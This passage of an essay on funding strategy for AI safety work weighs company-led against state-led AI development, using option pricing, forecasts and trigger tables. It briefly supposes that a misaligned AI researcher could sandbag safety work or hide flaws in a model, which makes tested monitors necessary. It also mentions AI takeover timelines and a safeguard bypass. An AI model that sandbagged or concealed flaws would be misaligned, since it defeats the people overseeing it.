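Leaving out company work understates the value of the reserve. If companies stayed in charge, the foundation could put the 45 units into company work at 10 points each instead of portable work at 8.

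### Where the financial analogy fails

The investment formula assumes that the investor knows the project's value today and is unsure only about its future value. The foundation is unsure about both, because it can't look up a team's value as it could a stock's price and has only its own estimates. It also has no record of past values from which to calculate a volatility, so using 20 percent only illustrates how the formula works.

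The standard derivation also needs a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, such as oil for an oil company. Pindyck explains that without such an asset, the investor can still calculate a threshold but has to choose the discount rate, because no theory gives the correct one. For the foundation, the closest match would be a prediction-market contract on a government takeover, but such contracts are thinly traded. Even a liquid contract would pay in money, and after a takeover the foundation would lack specialists with security clearances.

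The basic model also leaves out competitors who might act first. Pindyck notes that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to keep a rival out. The foundation competes with others for people. If only four senior people could plausibly lead any of the foundation's teams, a company may hire two of them while the foundation waits. The first group to offer a new state project a set of safety rules may also have far more influence than a group that offers better rules six months later. Another funder who pays for the same work is hardly a rival, because the foundation can spend its money on something else.

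Nobody knows the deadline for safety work, but the theory can allow for an uncertain one. In the working-paper version of their article, McDonald and Siegel (1982) include a constant yearly chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless. This has the same effect as adding that chance to the rate investors use to discount the future, while leaving the project's expected growth otherwise unchanged. In the example where the project had to be worth twice its cost, a 20 percent yearly chance raises β from 2 to 4 and lowers the threshold to 1.33 times the cost.

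The model therefore works for a deadline of unknown date, as long as the investor knows the odds. The foundation doesn't know them, and the odds of transformative AI probably change from year to year. The foundation can still use the formula to check how much the answer depends on whose estimate of the odds it accepts.

In the model, values also drift gradually, and the only sudden change possible is a fall to zero. A government takeover would abruptly raise the value of some of the foundation's projects and lower the value of others. The staged calculation is much simpler but represents this better.

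### When to do different kinds of work

People who study catastrophic risks have instead asked which work is best done early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one main reason to work later and several to work sooner.

The reason to work later is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have reached the same solution anyway. Ord, a philosopher, thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

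*Course setting* means finding out whether a field is going in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. It does more good the earlier it happens. The same is true of training, better management and anything else that makes people permanently more effective, and of recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought an hour of this kind of early work might produce a hundred hours of work later.

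*Serial depth* is the number of steps that people have to do one after another. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early. Examples from business suggested that serial depth required starting a couple of years ahead at most, so it didn't justify starting decades early.

Ord concluded that people should concentrate on direction and growth first and do most research on specific risks later. But that advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For a foundation that expects such AI within a few years, the same reasoning implies that the time for research on specific risks has already come, and that recruits have little time left to recruit others.

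Nobody knows what clearance rules a state project would set, or which department would run it, so detailed plans made now could easily be wrong. But the clearance team has a reason to start early, because vetting has to finish before the specialists can begin work, and extra money can't make the two happen at once. The staged option handles both concerns quite well if the readiness money goes to the slow steps, such as starting a few applications, and detailed plans are left until later.

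Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about allocating risk reduction across time, gave a reason to prioritize scenarios in which danger comes early. Only the people working now can help in those scenarios, and diminishing returns have hardly set in, whereas many more people will have worked on the problem if danger comes late. The same argument applies to an early government takeover, since almost nobody might be prepared for it.

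In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled how much of their capital funders should spend on AI safety each year and how much they should invest. Invested money grows, but it can't help if AGI arrives before anyone spends it. They tentatively concluded that funders should be spending faster than they were. The model covers AI safety spending as a whole, so a funder could follow its spending schedule and still have to decide whether to wait for news about who will lead development, companies or states.

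### Why certainty about timing won't come in time

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In March 2026, his median estimate was 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years away. Like Sarma and colleagues, he rejects waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, since only the crudest responses will be possible by then. He also warns officials against picking whichever plausible date they like best, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the 80 percent chance that it won't.

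In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord again warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

The foundation may learn whether companies or states will lead development before it learns when transformative AI will arrive. But the two are connected, because a government is most likely to take over when AI suddenly looks dangerous or militarily decisive. The foundation might therefore learn who is in charge just as it runs out of time to respond.

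Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by putting somewhat more into short-timeline work than the odds alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, but that people already working on AI risk may do too much. In his example, a book takes five years to have an effect, and if there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

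He also considers how different the world might be if AI arrives late. By 2035 there would have been two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt. He therefore advises less enthusiasm for plans that fit only the current situation. For the foundation, this counts against company work that depends on particular executives and state-project work that depends on a particular administration. Portable work is less affected, as long as it doesn't depend too closely on the design of today's models.

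With Ord's odds, an investor would still be fairly patient. A 1 in 5 chance over five years is about 4 or 5 percent a year. Adding that to the interest rate in McDonald and Siegel's model, with no expected growth and 20 percent volatility, lowers the threshold for investing from 2 times the cost to about 1.6 times.

### Waiting for cheaper research

AI may soon do much of the research that people do now, which gives the foundation another reason to wait. If, two years from now, AI agents could do a methods team's work for a tenth of the price, money saved until then would buy ten times as much of that work.

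OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on November 18, 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, coding agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

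Suppose every task takes a person two to four hours and, generously, that agents do their share for free. The agents' success rate doubled from March to October, but the share of tasks people had to do fell only from 77 to 54 percent, so the same staff could complete at most 0.77/0.54, or 1.43, times as many tasks. A foundation that saved its money over those seven months would then have come out ahead only if the delay reduced the value of its work by less than 30 percent.

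The agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Prices for a given ability may well fall, but a foundation that wants the best agents would compete with companies that can pay much more. Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

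Faster AI research also shortens the time in which safety work can be useful. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the nonprofit METR estimated in November, after an 11-week investigation, that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration, but the public version of its report left out the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change.

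The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of this estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

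One of the forecast's methods, a straight-line projection of recent progress, puts the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Another, based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, puts it in mid-2028. But most of the methods assume that recent trends will continue, and Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why their earlier model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain skeptical. In a separate METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, so better data may not settle the disagreement.

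A project that pays off only at the end of 2027, and is useless once AI outperforms the experts, would keep between 35 and 65 percent of its value on Lifland and colleagues' odds. An even chance of AI outperforming the experts within about 14 months would lower the investment threshold to around 1.2 times the cost, from 1.6 on Ord's odds. The foundation can fund a project worth twice its cost without deciding whose odds are right, but a project worth 1.4 times its cost should start now on Lifland and colleagues' odds and wait on Ord's.

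The work most worth postponing is work that AI will probably do well later. If the methods team needs to run 500 variations of an experiment, it might reasonably wait six months. It shouldn't put off building ways to check the results. A misaligned AI researcher could deliberately do poor safety work or hide a flaw in the next model, so people would need tested monitors before they could rely on its work. Human researchers also have to choose the questions and gain enough experience to notice a bad answer. These steps have to be done in order, and AI agents become useful for safety only after people have finished some of them.

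The value of waiting for AI labor also depends on whether companies or states lead development. While companies sell access to their best models, the foundation can turn its reserve into research within days. If a government closes off those models, the reserve will buy only older ones, just when the state project is using the best agents to move faster. A foundation that saves mainly to spend on research done by AI should therefore save less as a government takeover becomes more likely, even though it would want a larger reserve for the clearance team.

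## Which signals to watch and when to change course

Under its staged plan, the foundation holds back 45 of its 100 illustrative units until it knows whether companies or states will lead. It may never know for certain, so it has to decide whether news such as an executive order, a leaked request from an intelligence agency, or a forecast that moves ten points in a week is a reason to move money.

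News is useful for this decision if it arrives early enough for the new work to be ready, is more likely under one regime than the other, and is strong enough to change what the foundation funds. Most news doesn't meet all three conditions.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The strength of a signal is its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing it if a state will lead divided by the chance of seeing it if companies will. If a law would pass in 60 percent of the futures where a state leads and 20 percent of those where companies do, its passage has a ratio of 3. Even dramatic news is not evidence for either outcome if its ratio is 1.

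Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new probability. At *p* = 0.4, the odds of a state-led regime are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives odds of 2, which is a probability of about 0.67.

On the illustrative payoffs, state-project work becomes the best single choice when *p* rises above 6/11 (odds of 6/5). Starting from odds of 2/3, the foundation should switch to state-project work if it sees evidence more than 1.8 times as likely under a state-led regime as under a company-led one (6/5 ÷ 2/3 = 1.8). Company work becomes the best choice when *p* falls below 2/7 (odds of 2/5), which requires a likelihood ratio below 0.6. Portable work remains the best choice when the ratio is between 0.6 and 1.8.

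Suppose a signal points to the correct regime 80 percent of the time. If it points to a state, *p* rises to 0.73 and state-project work is worth 9.27. If it points to companies, *p* falls to 0.14 and company work is worth 8.86. The signal points to a state 44 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), so the expected value is 0.44 × 9.27 + 0.56 × 8.86 = 9.04, compared with 7.6 for choosing now. Waiting for this signal is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the work's value by less than about 16 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other illustrative signals.

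| How often the signal is right | *p* if it points to a state | *p* if it points to companies | Expected value per unit | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 7.60 | None |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 8.16 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.14 | 9.04 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.07 | 9.92 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 10.80 | 30% |

A signal that is right 60 percent of the time doesn't help a foundation choosing one kind of work, because the foundation would choose portable work whatever the signal showed.

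A foundation that can split its money benefits from even a weak signal, but has less reason to wait for a strong one. With square-root returns and 100 units, the 80 percent signal raises the expected total from 118.3 points to 124.0, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that total by less than about 5 percent. The foundation should still change its budget a lot once the signal arrives, raising the share for state-project work from 26 percent to 55 percent if the signal points to a state, or cutting it to 8 percent if it points to companies.

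Timing can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the foundation learns for certain who will lead, but too late to get anyone through vetting. Its best choice after a takeover is portable work, worth 7, so the late signal gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, compared with 9.04 for the 80 percent signal that arrives in time.

A signal can also be very strong evidence but appear too rarely to be of much use. Suppose a leak about a secret government training run would occur in 30 percent of state-led futures and 3 percent of private-led ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, but the foundation would see such a leak only about 14 percent of the time, and planning around it raises the expected value only to 8.09.

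These results weaken the case for the staged plan, which had an expected total of 812 points when the foundation could be certain before committing its reserve. If it must commit the reserve based on the 80 percent signal, the total falls to 762, barely above the 760 for putting everything into portable work at once. Letting the reserve go to company work when the signal points that way raises the total to 787. Holding a reserve is therefore worthwhile only if the foundation has good signals for when to release it or can spend it whichever way the signal points.

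### Candidate signals

Each obvious signal has a strong form and a weaker one that looks similar in a headline. The ratios below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Strong form | Ratio | Weaker form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Officials can legally block any frontier model | 3 | Companies submit models for voluntary tests | 1.2 |
| Classified training | The government directs a frontier training run and keeps the model | 10 | A company adapts a finished model for classified use | 1.1 |
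| Clearances | Most frontier researchers need one | 3 | Researchers on one sensitive subject need one | 1.3 |
| Equity | The government gets voting control or a veto | 2 | The government gets a small passive stake | 1.1 |
| Priority orders for computing power | A state project's training runs come before the companies' own | 4 | Military users get faster service | 1.2 |
| An end to outside publication | The government must approve research papers | 2 | Companies choose to publish less | 1 |

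On these figures, any one of the strong forms would be enough to move the foundation from portable to state-project work, but no single weaker form would. The six weaker forms aren't independent, because one worried administration could produce most of them in a month. Together they would have a ratio of about 2.3 if they were independent, but they are probably not much stronger evidence than the best of them alone.

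*Approval before release* has produced the most evidence in 2026, but that evidence is hard to interpret. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to take both models offline for more than two weeks before access gradually returned, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The restriction was a strong signal, but it was mostly reversed within weeks.

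In July two people told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because deciding who can use a model is separate from deciding whether to release it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. If that is right, the government gained more in 2026 than information and one release decision.

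The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system but doesn't know which models it covers. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found many details confidential. So the trigger "companies need the government's approval" may already have been met without outsiders being able to tell.

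Mandatory testing alone would be weak evidence that states will lead AI development, since some companies want it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for security requirements on developers and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Such a law could still let the company decide whether to release a model, so the trigger for changing course should be a government gaining the power to block a release.

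*Clearances and publication* came up together in December. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA was considering clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a first look at any significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

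Even if every detail is right, this is evidence about only one subject, which the NSA would care about whether companies or states led development. The US government also restricted cryptography in the 1990s without taking over the software industry. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 seems about right, which would raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.46, not enough to change course. The same demand for researchers who train general models would be stronger evidence.

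The most useful signal would be what happens after a company refuses a government request. Companies are still in charge of their research if the one that refused carries on unharmed, but not if a binding order follows. Another report of a company agreeing would be much weaker evidence, since companies may agree for reasons of their own.

Staffing news needs similar care. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers OpenAI's reported recruitment from the CIA. A company would recruit this way whether it was defending its own secrets or moving into a state project, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes that AI companies vet staff according to risk so that they can keep hiring foreign researchers. Such vetting would leave the hiring decision with the company, whereas the government decides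 who gets or keeps a security clearance.

US government *equity* stakes in AI companies are so far only talk. In June, Trump described such stakes as a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Asked that autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A stake that a company offers voluntarily is weak evidence of state control.

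Classified training and priority orders for computing power are the signals to take most seriously. The Cairo Review puts both in its third stage of state control, and in June it said the United States had not yet reached that stage. These signals are also the easiest to hide, so a foundation could see their effects before it sees the signals themselves. For example, several well-known researchers might stop publishing and refuse to say where they work.

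The absence of news is also evidence. Suppose a binding approval rule has a 40 percent chance of appearing each year if a state is going to lead and a 10 percent chance if companies are. A year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and lowers *p*, the probability that a state will lead, from 0.4 to 0.31. A second year without one lowers it to 0.23, and company work becomes the best choice.

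### Using a forecast as a signal

Dividing the new odds by the old odds converts a change in a forecast into a ratio. Metaculus's forecast of a US government takeover before 2029 was 23 percent in June 2026. A rise to 35 percent would give a ratio of 1.8, and a fall to 15 percent a ratio of about 0.6. These are the two levels at which the foundation would change its choice, if it believed the forecasters had learned something it hadn't.

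The same forecast was 20 percent in October 2025. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the arrival of Mythos both came between the two forecasts, yet the total change has a ratio of only 1.2. By comparison, a ratio of 3 for a single news story looks high.

Forecasters read the same news as the foundation, so the foundation shouldn't update on an executive order and then again on the resulting jump in the forecast. The forecast probability for a question with a deadline also falls as time runs out, even if a takeover in the 2030s is as likely as before. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasts can influence what they predict. Takeover forecasts might too, if officials came to expect a takeover and started preparing for one.

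### Causes that come before control

Most of the strong signals appear after control has shifted. The foundation can get earlier warning by watching for conditions that would make a government want control. The Cairo Review names four possible causes of tighter American control.

- **A capability threshold.** A model becomes widely recognized as dangerous in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. The Cairo Review counts Mythos as an early case, and the December worries about encryption look like another.
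- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability, or can't evaluate it independently. The voluntary testing program should make this less likely.
- **Military dependence.** Armed forces come to rely on the models and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the NSA's use of Mythos both point this way.
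- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, for instance, or a rival's military use of frontier AI seems to threaten the American lead. No event of 2026 clearly fits.

These causes give earlier warning but weaker evidence. A dangerous model might lead to a state project, or it might lead to stricter testing with companies still in charge, which is mostly what happened with Mythos. The foundation can respond to a cause with an inexpensive step, such as starting a few clearance applications, and keep the larger sums for signs of actual state control.

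In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues propose five domains of indicators for tracking AI capabilities: novel reasoning, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and sensitive capabilities such as hacking and biology. None of them measures who controls development, but sensitive capabilities and research automation bear directly on The Cairo Review's first cause, so they are worth watching here too.

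The report advises decision-makers to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. The 50 percent threshold is hard to apply. OpenAI's October figures for its agents, for example, are success rates on tasks of a given length, which provide little evidence about the share of all research that AI has automated. AI companies also own much of the best data and have a motive to emphasize how much AI contributes.

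Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed many remarkable thresholds, none of which changed policy much by itself, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger always starts a review but moves money automatically only when the move is small or easy to reverse. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they prefer checking several imperfect indicators often to relying on one definitive measure.

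### A plan that includes its own changes

*Dynamic adaptive planning*, which has a chapter in Marchau, Walker and colleagues' book on decisions under deep uncertainty, builds such changes into a plan from the start. Planners begin with a *basic plan* that they can carry out now, and ask what would make it fail. They deal with the most likely problems immediately and hedge against others. Then they choose *signposts*, the facts they will track, and give each one a *trigger*, the value at which they will act.

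Planners prepare a response to every trigger in advance. A *defensive* action protects the basic plan, a *corrective* action adjusts it, and a *capitalizing* action takes advantage of an opportunity. If the plan's main assumptions have failed, planners reassess the whole plan.

The foundation could use the staged plan as its basic plan, with 50 units for portable work, 5 for readiness and 45 in reserve. A short trigger table for that plan might look like this, with illustrative thresholds and amounts.

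| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | Officials can legally block any frontier model, and the power has lasted 30 days | Move 15 reserve units to state-project work | Governance officer | February 15, 2027 |
| Clearances | At least two companies need clearances for most frontier researchers | Start applications for every willing specialist on the list | Governance officer | January 15, 2027 |
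| Classified training | Two independent sources confirm that the government directs a frontier run and will keep the model | Reassess the plan within a week, with the whole reserve available for state-project work | Director | January 15, 2027 |
| Publication | The government proposes to review AI safety papers before publication | Ask the methods team to finish and publish its tools | Research officer | January 15, 2027 |
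| Forecasts | The Metaculus forecast stays above 35 or below 15 percent for 30 days | Revise *p*, but move no money on this alone | Analyst | January 15, 2027 |
| Limits on state power | Congress or a court denies the government power to block releases | Move 15 reserve units to company work | Governance officer | February 15, 2027 |

The February reviews follow the end of the White House task force's 120-day window. None of the owners runs a team that would receive the money, because the head of the clearance team, for example, would have an obvious reason to predict a takeover. The 30-day condition would probably have kept the foundation from moving money in response to the Fable 5 order. If the next order is permanent, the condition will delay moving money by a month, so the clearance applications don't have to wait for it.

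### How trigger plans fail

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the next step. Auckland Council describes how planners for rising seas choose a trigger, such as an agreed frequency of floods, that is reached before serious damage occurs. If vetting takes a year and starts only when a state project opens, the clearance team will not be ready until a year later. The foundation should work backward from the date it needs people ready, and if no signal would come a year ahead, it should start some of the vetting without one.

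A foundation can also overreact by counting several reports of one event as separate evidence. According to Constantin, The Information, the New York Times, Axios and Reuters each reported part of the story on AI and encryption within about a week of the first report in late 2026. A foundation that gave each story a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them would raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.77 and move its money to state-project work. If all four stories report one event, the combined ratio is still about 1.5 and *p* is 0.5, which leaves portable work ahead. It helps to log events instead of articles, and to note what was already known when the foundation last set *p*.

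Plans also go wrong when they ignore the losses from switching. Closing a team wastes its half-finished research, and its people may not come back. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about national research programs, where stopping and starting with each new forecast is expensive. Suppose moving a unit out of portable work loses 1 illustrative point. State-project work then has to beat portable work by more than 1 point, so the foundation should switch only when *p* passes 7/11, or about 0.64. Starting from *p* = 0.4, that requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 instead of 1.8. A move to company work requires a ratio below 0.25 instead of 0.6.

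The switching cost also applies to moving back, so a foundation that had switched to state-project work should return to portable work only if *p* fell below 5/11, or about 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.64, it should stay with whatever it is already funding. The switching cost reduces the value of the 80 percent signal from 1.44 to 0.44 points per unit. Uncommitted money avoids most of this cost, so under the trigger table, the reserve moves first and existing teams stay in place.

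Finally, a trigger may fire without anyone acting on it. Mengesha notes that organizations resist explicit triggers because they limit managers' discretion, and that monitoring without steady funding dwindles to occasional check-ins. Mengesha wants companies and governments to file crisis plans that name their triggers and the resources set aside for each response. Some of them might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

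The foundation could adopt a small version of the bond by showing its trigger table to two other funders and agreeing to a penalty for inaction. If a trigger fires, the board would have 30 days to act or give those funders written reasons for not acting. If it did neither, 5 units of the reserve would go to one of them. Allowing written reasons keeps the triggers from becoming the automatic trip wires that RAND warns about.

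The board also needs to expect false alarms. When the 80 percent signal points to a state, it is wrong 27 percent of the time. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed detections let harm build up unnoticed. A board that knows this error rate in advance is less likely to abandon the whole table after the first mistake.

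## Spending to change who controls development

People who work on AI policy influence who ends up in charge of development, sometimes without meaning to. So far the foundation has treated the development regime the way the strawberry trader treats rain, as something to forecast and prepare for but not change.

The most obvious way to spend money on changing who controls development is advocacy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies won large defense contracts in the same period. This doesn't prove that their lobbying worked, though many well-paid people evidently believe that lobbying is effective.

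Research on risks can also change who controls development. Officials restricted Fable 5 after hearing of a way around its safeguards, and a safety nonprofit that published a similar finding might prompt a similar order. Practical help can shift control too. A pool of specialists with security clearances makes a state project easier, while better company policies give the state less reason to start one.

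### What a fixed probability leaves out

The foundation's payoff table gives the value of each kind of work within a regime, but not how good the regime itself would be. State-project work is worth 12 illustrative points if a state leads and 2 if companies do, so a foundation that had funded a lot of it could raise its own score by campaigning for a state takeover. The higher score would not show that the takeover was an improvement, since the work might be worth more only because state leadership is more dangerous.

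To value a campaign, the foundation needs two more numbers. One is Δ*p*, how much the campaign changes the probability of a regime. The other is *D*, how much better things go under the better regime than under the worse one. If the foundation knew which regime was better, the campaign would be worth Δ*p* × *D*.

It doesn't know. Let *q* be the chance that it has judged correctly which regime is better. With probability *q* the campaign gains Δ*p* × *D*, and with probability 1 − *q* it loses the same amount, so the expected value is

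Δ*p* × *D* × (2*q* − 1)

The campaign keeps 80 percent of its value at *q* = 0.9 and half at 0.75. At 0.55 it keeps only a tenth, even though a funder who is 55 percent sure has an opinion and might argue strongly for it.

Suppose *D* is 10,000 points on the foundation's scale and one unit of advocacy moves *p* by a tenth of a percentage point. That unit is worth 10 points if the foundation is certain it is pushing in the right direction, but only 1 point at *q* = 0.55. To beat portable work, worth 7.6 points at *p* = 0.4, the foundation would have to be at least 88 percent sure of the direction. Under the formula, a mistake does as much harm as a success does good. If backing the wrong regime instead did twice as much harm, the campaign would have a negative expected value below *q* = 2/3.

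The value of ordinary grants should include the same term. If each unit of clearance work raised the probability of a takeover by 0.02 percentage points, this side effect would add 2 points if state control is better and subtract 2 if it is worse. State-project work would then be worth 8 instead of 6 to a funder certain that state control is better, which puts it ahead of portable work, and 4 to a funder certain that it is worse. For a funder at *q* = 0.55, the side effect averages only 0.2 points. The earlier calculations are therefore reasonably accurate for a funder with no firm view about who should lead, but they can be badly wrong for a funder with a firm view.

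### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful public attempt to work out how sure anyone can be about the effects of changing who controls development. It examines three effects of the United States merging its AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader.

A single project would avoid *race dynamics* between Western developers, though teams inside it might compete. Regulation could also slow several projects down without merging them. A merger would remove some benefits of competition, since rivals scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety work to look responsible.

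Pooling the West's computing power in one government project might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause later. But China might centralize too, or blockade Taiwan, and a large government project could be slow and bureaucratic. A project set up to beat China would also be politically harder to stop when stopping mattered.

They are more confident about *concentration of power*. Part of the worry, as in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, is that a single project would have fewer outsiders able and motivated to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to share its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay attention to only so many projects. Rules could counter some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from buying political advertising.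 But a monopoly would follow such rules only as long as somebody enforced them, while a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, with or without such rules.

Information security looks like the best argument for merging, since a single project would have fewer systems to defend and the government could help defend them. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project's model would be harder to steal. But they also expect the project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and they can't tell which effect is larger. They guess that centralizing would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China.

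They conclude that centralization is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They list seven ways they might be wrong, including their estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, which is below 10 percent and lower than many of their readers' estimates.

### The objections, and the replies

Several readers thought the analysis was too favorable to a world with multiple projects. One objected that security across several projects is only as good as the weakest project's. Another gave an example in which a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing from one central project, but a 33 percent chance against each of three smaller ones because the thief's effort is divided. The chance of at least one theft from the three is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent.

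Hadshar replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project, and that the government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard. A crash program might also employ 1,000 people where three companies had employed 300 in total, giving spies more people to recruit. The reply is fair, but each project would need strong security. On the reader's assumptions, three projects are as safe as the central one only if a thief's chance of success against each is below about 21 percent.

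A second objection is that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters. More projects mean more draws, and if destroying is easier than defending, one bad draw outweighs several good ones. Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest by sharing a way to align AI or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. The objector had seen little sign of companies giving such things away. Davidson later said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were better than six.

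Others pointed out that a merger might slow progress a lot, which people worried about alignment would see as an advantage. Davidson didn't want a slowdown caused by incompetence, because someone has to use the extra time to do the safety work well.

Another popular argument is that centralization is coming anyway, so it is better to get a good version early. Forethought disputes the premise. Rising costs could reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, and the government can involve itself through contracts and partnerships. A regulator could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If centralization is coming anyway, Δ*p* is close to zero, so a campaign to bring it about would waste money, and only work on shaping the version that arrives would be worth anything.

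Hadshar and Davidson recommend working to improve whichever arrangement arises, whether one project or several, over trying to change which one does. They think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two arrangements. A single project might do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Several projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes safety features for a state project without lobbying for one.

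A reader who disagreed with parts of the analysis gave a practical reason for accepting the advice. The president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralize, then leave the details to people below them, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. In the formula, work on the details has a larger effect per dollar, and its *q* is close to 1 because almost everyone can agree that an accountable project is better than an unaccountable one.

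### Plan A as a bet on one regime

The opposite strategy is to pick the best regime and try to bring it about. MIRI does this by advocating a halt to development. The most detailed example is the US–China deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction, and the least bad plan it knows of.

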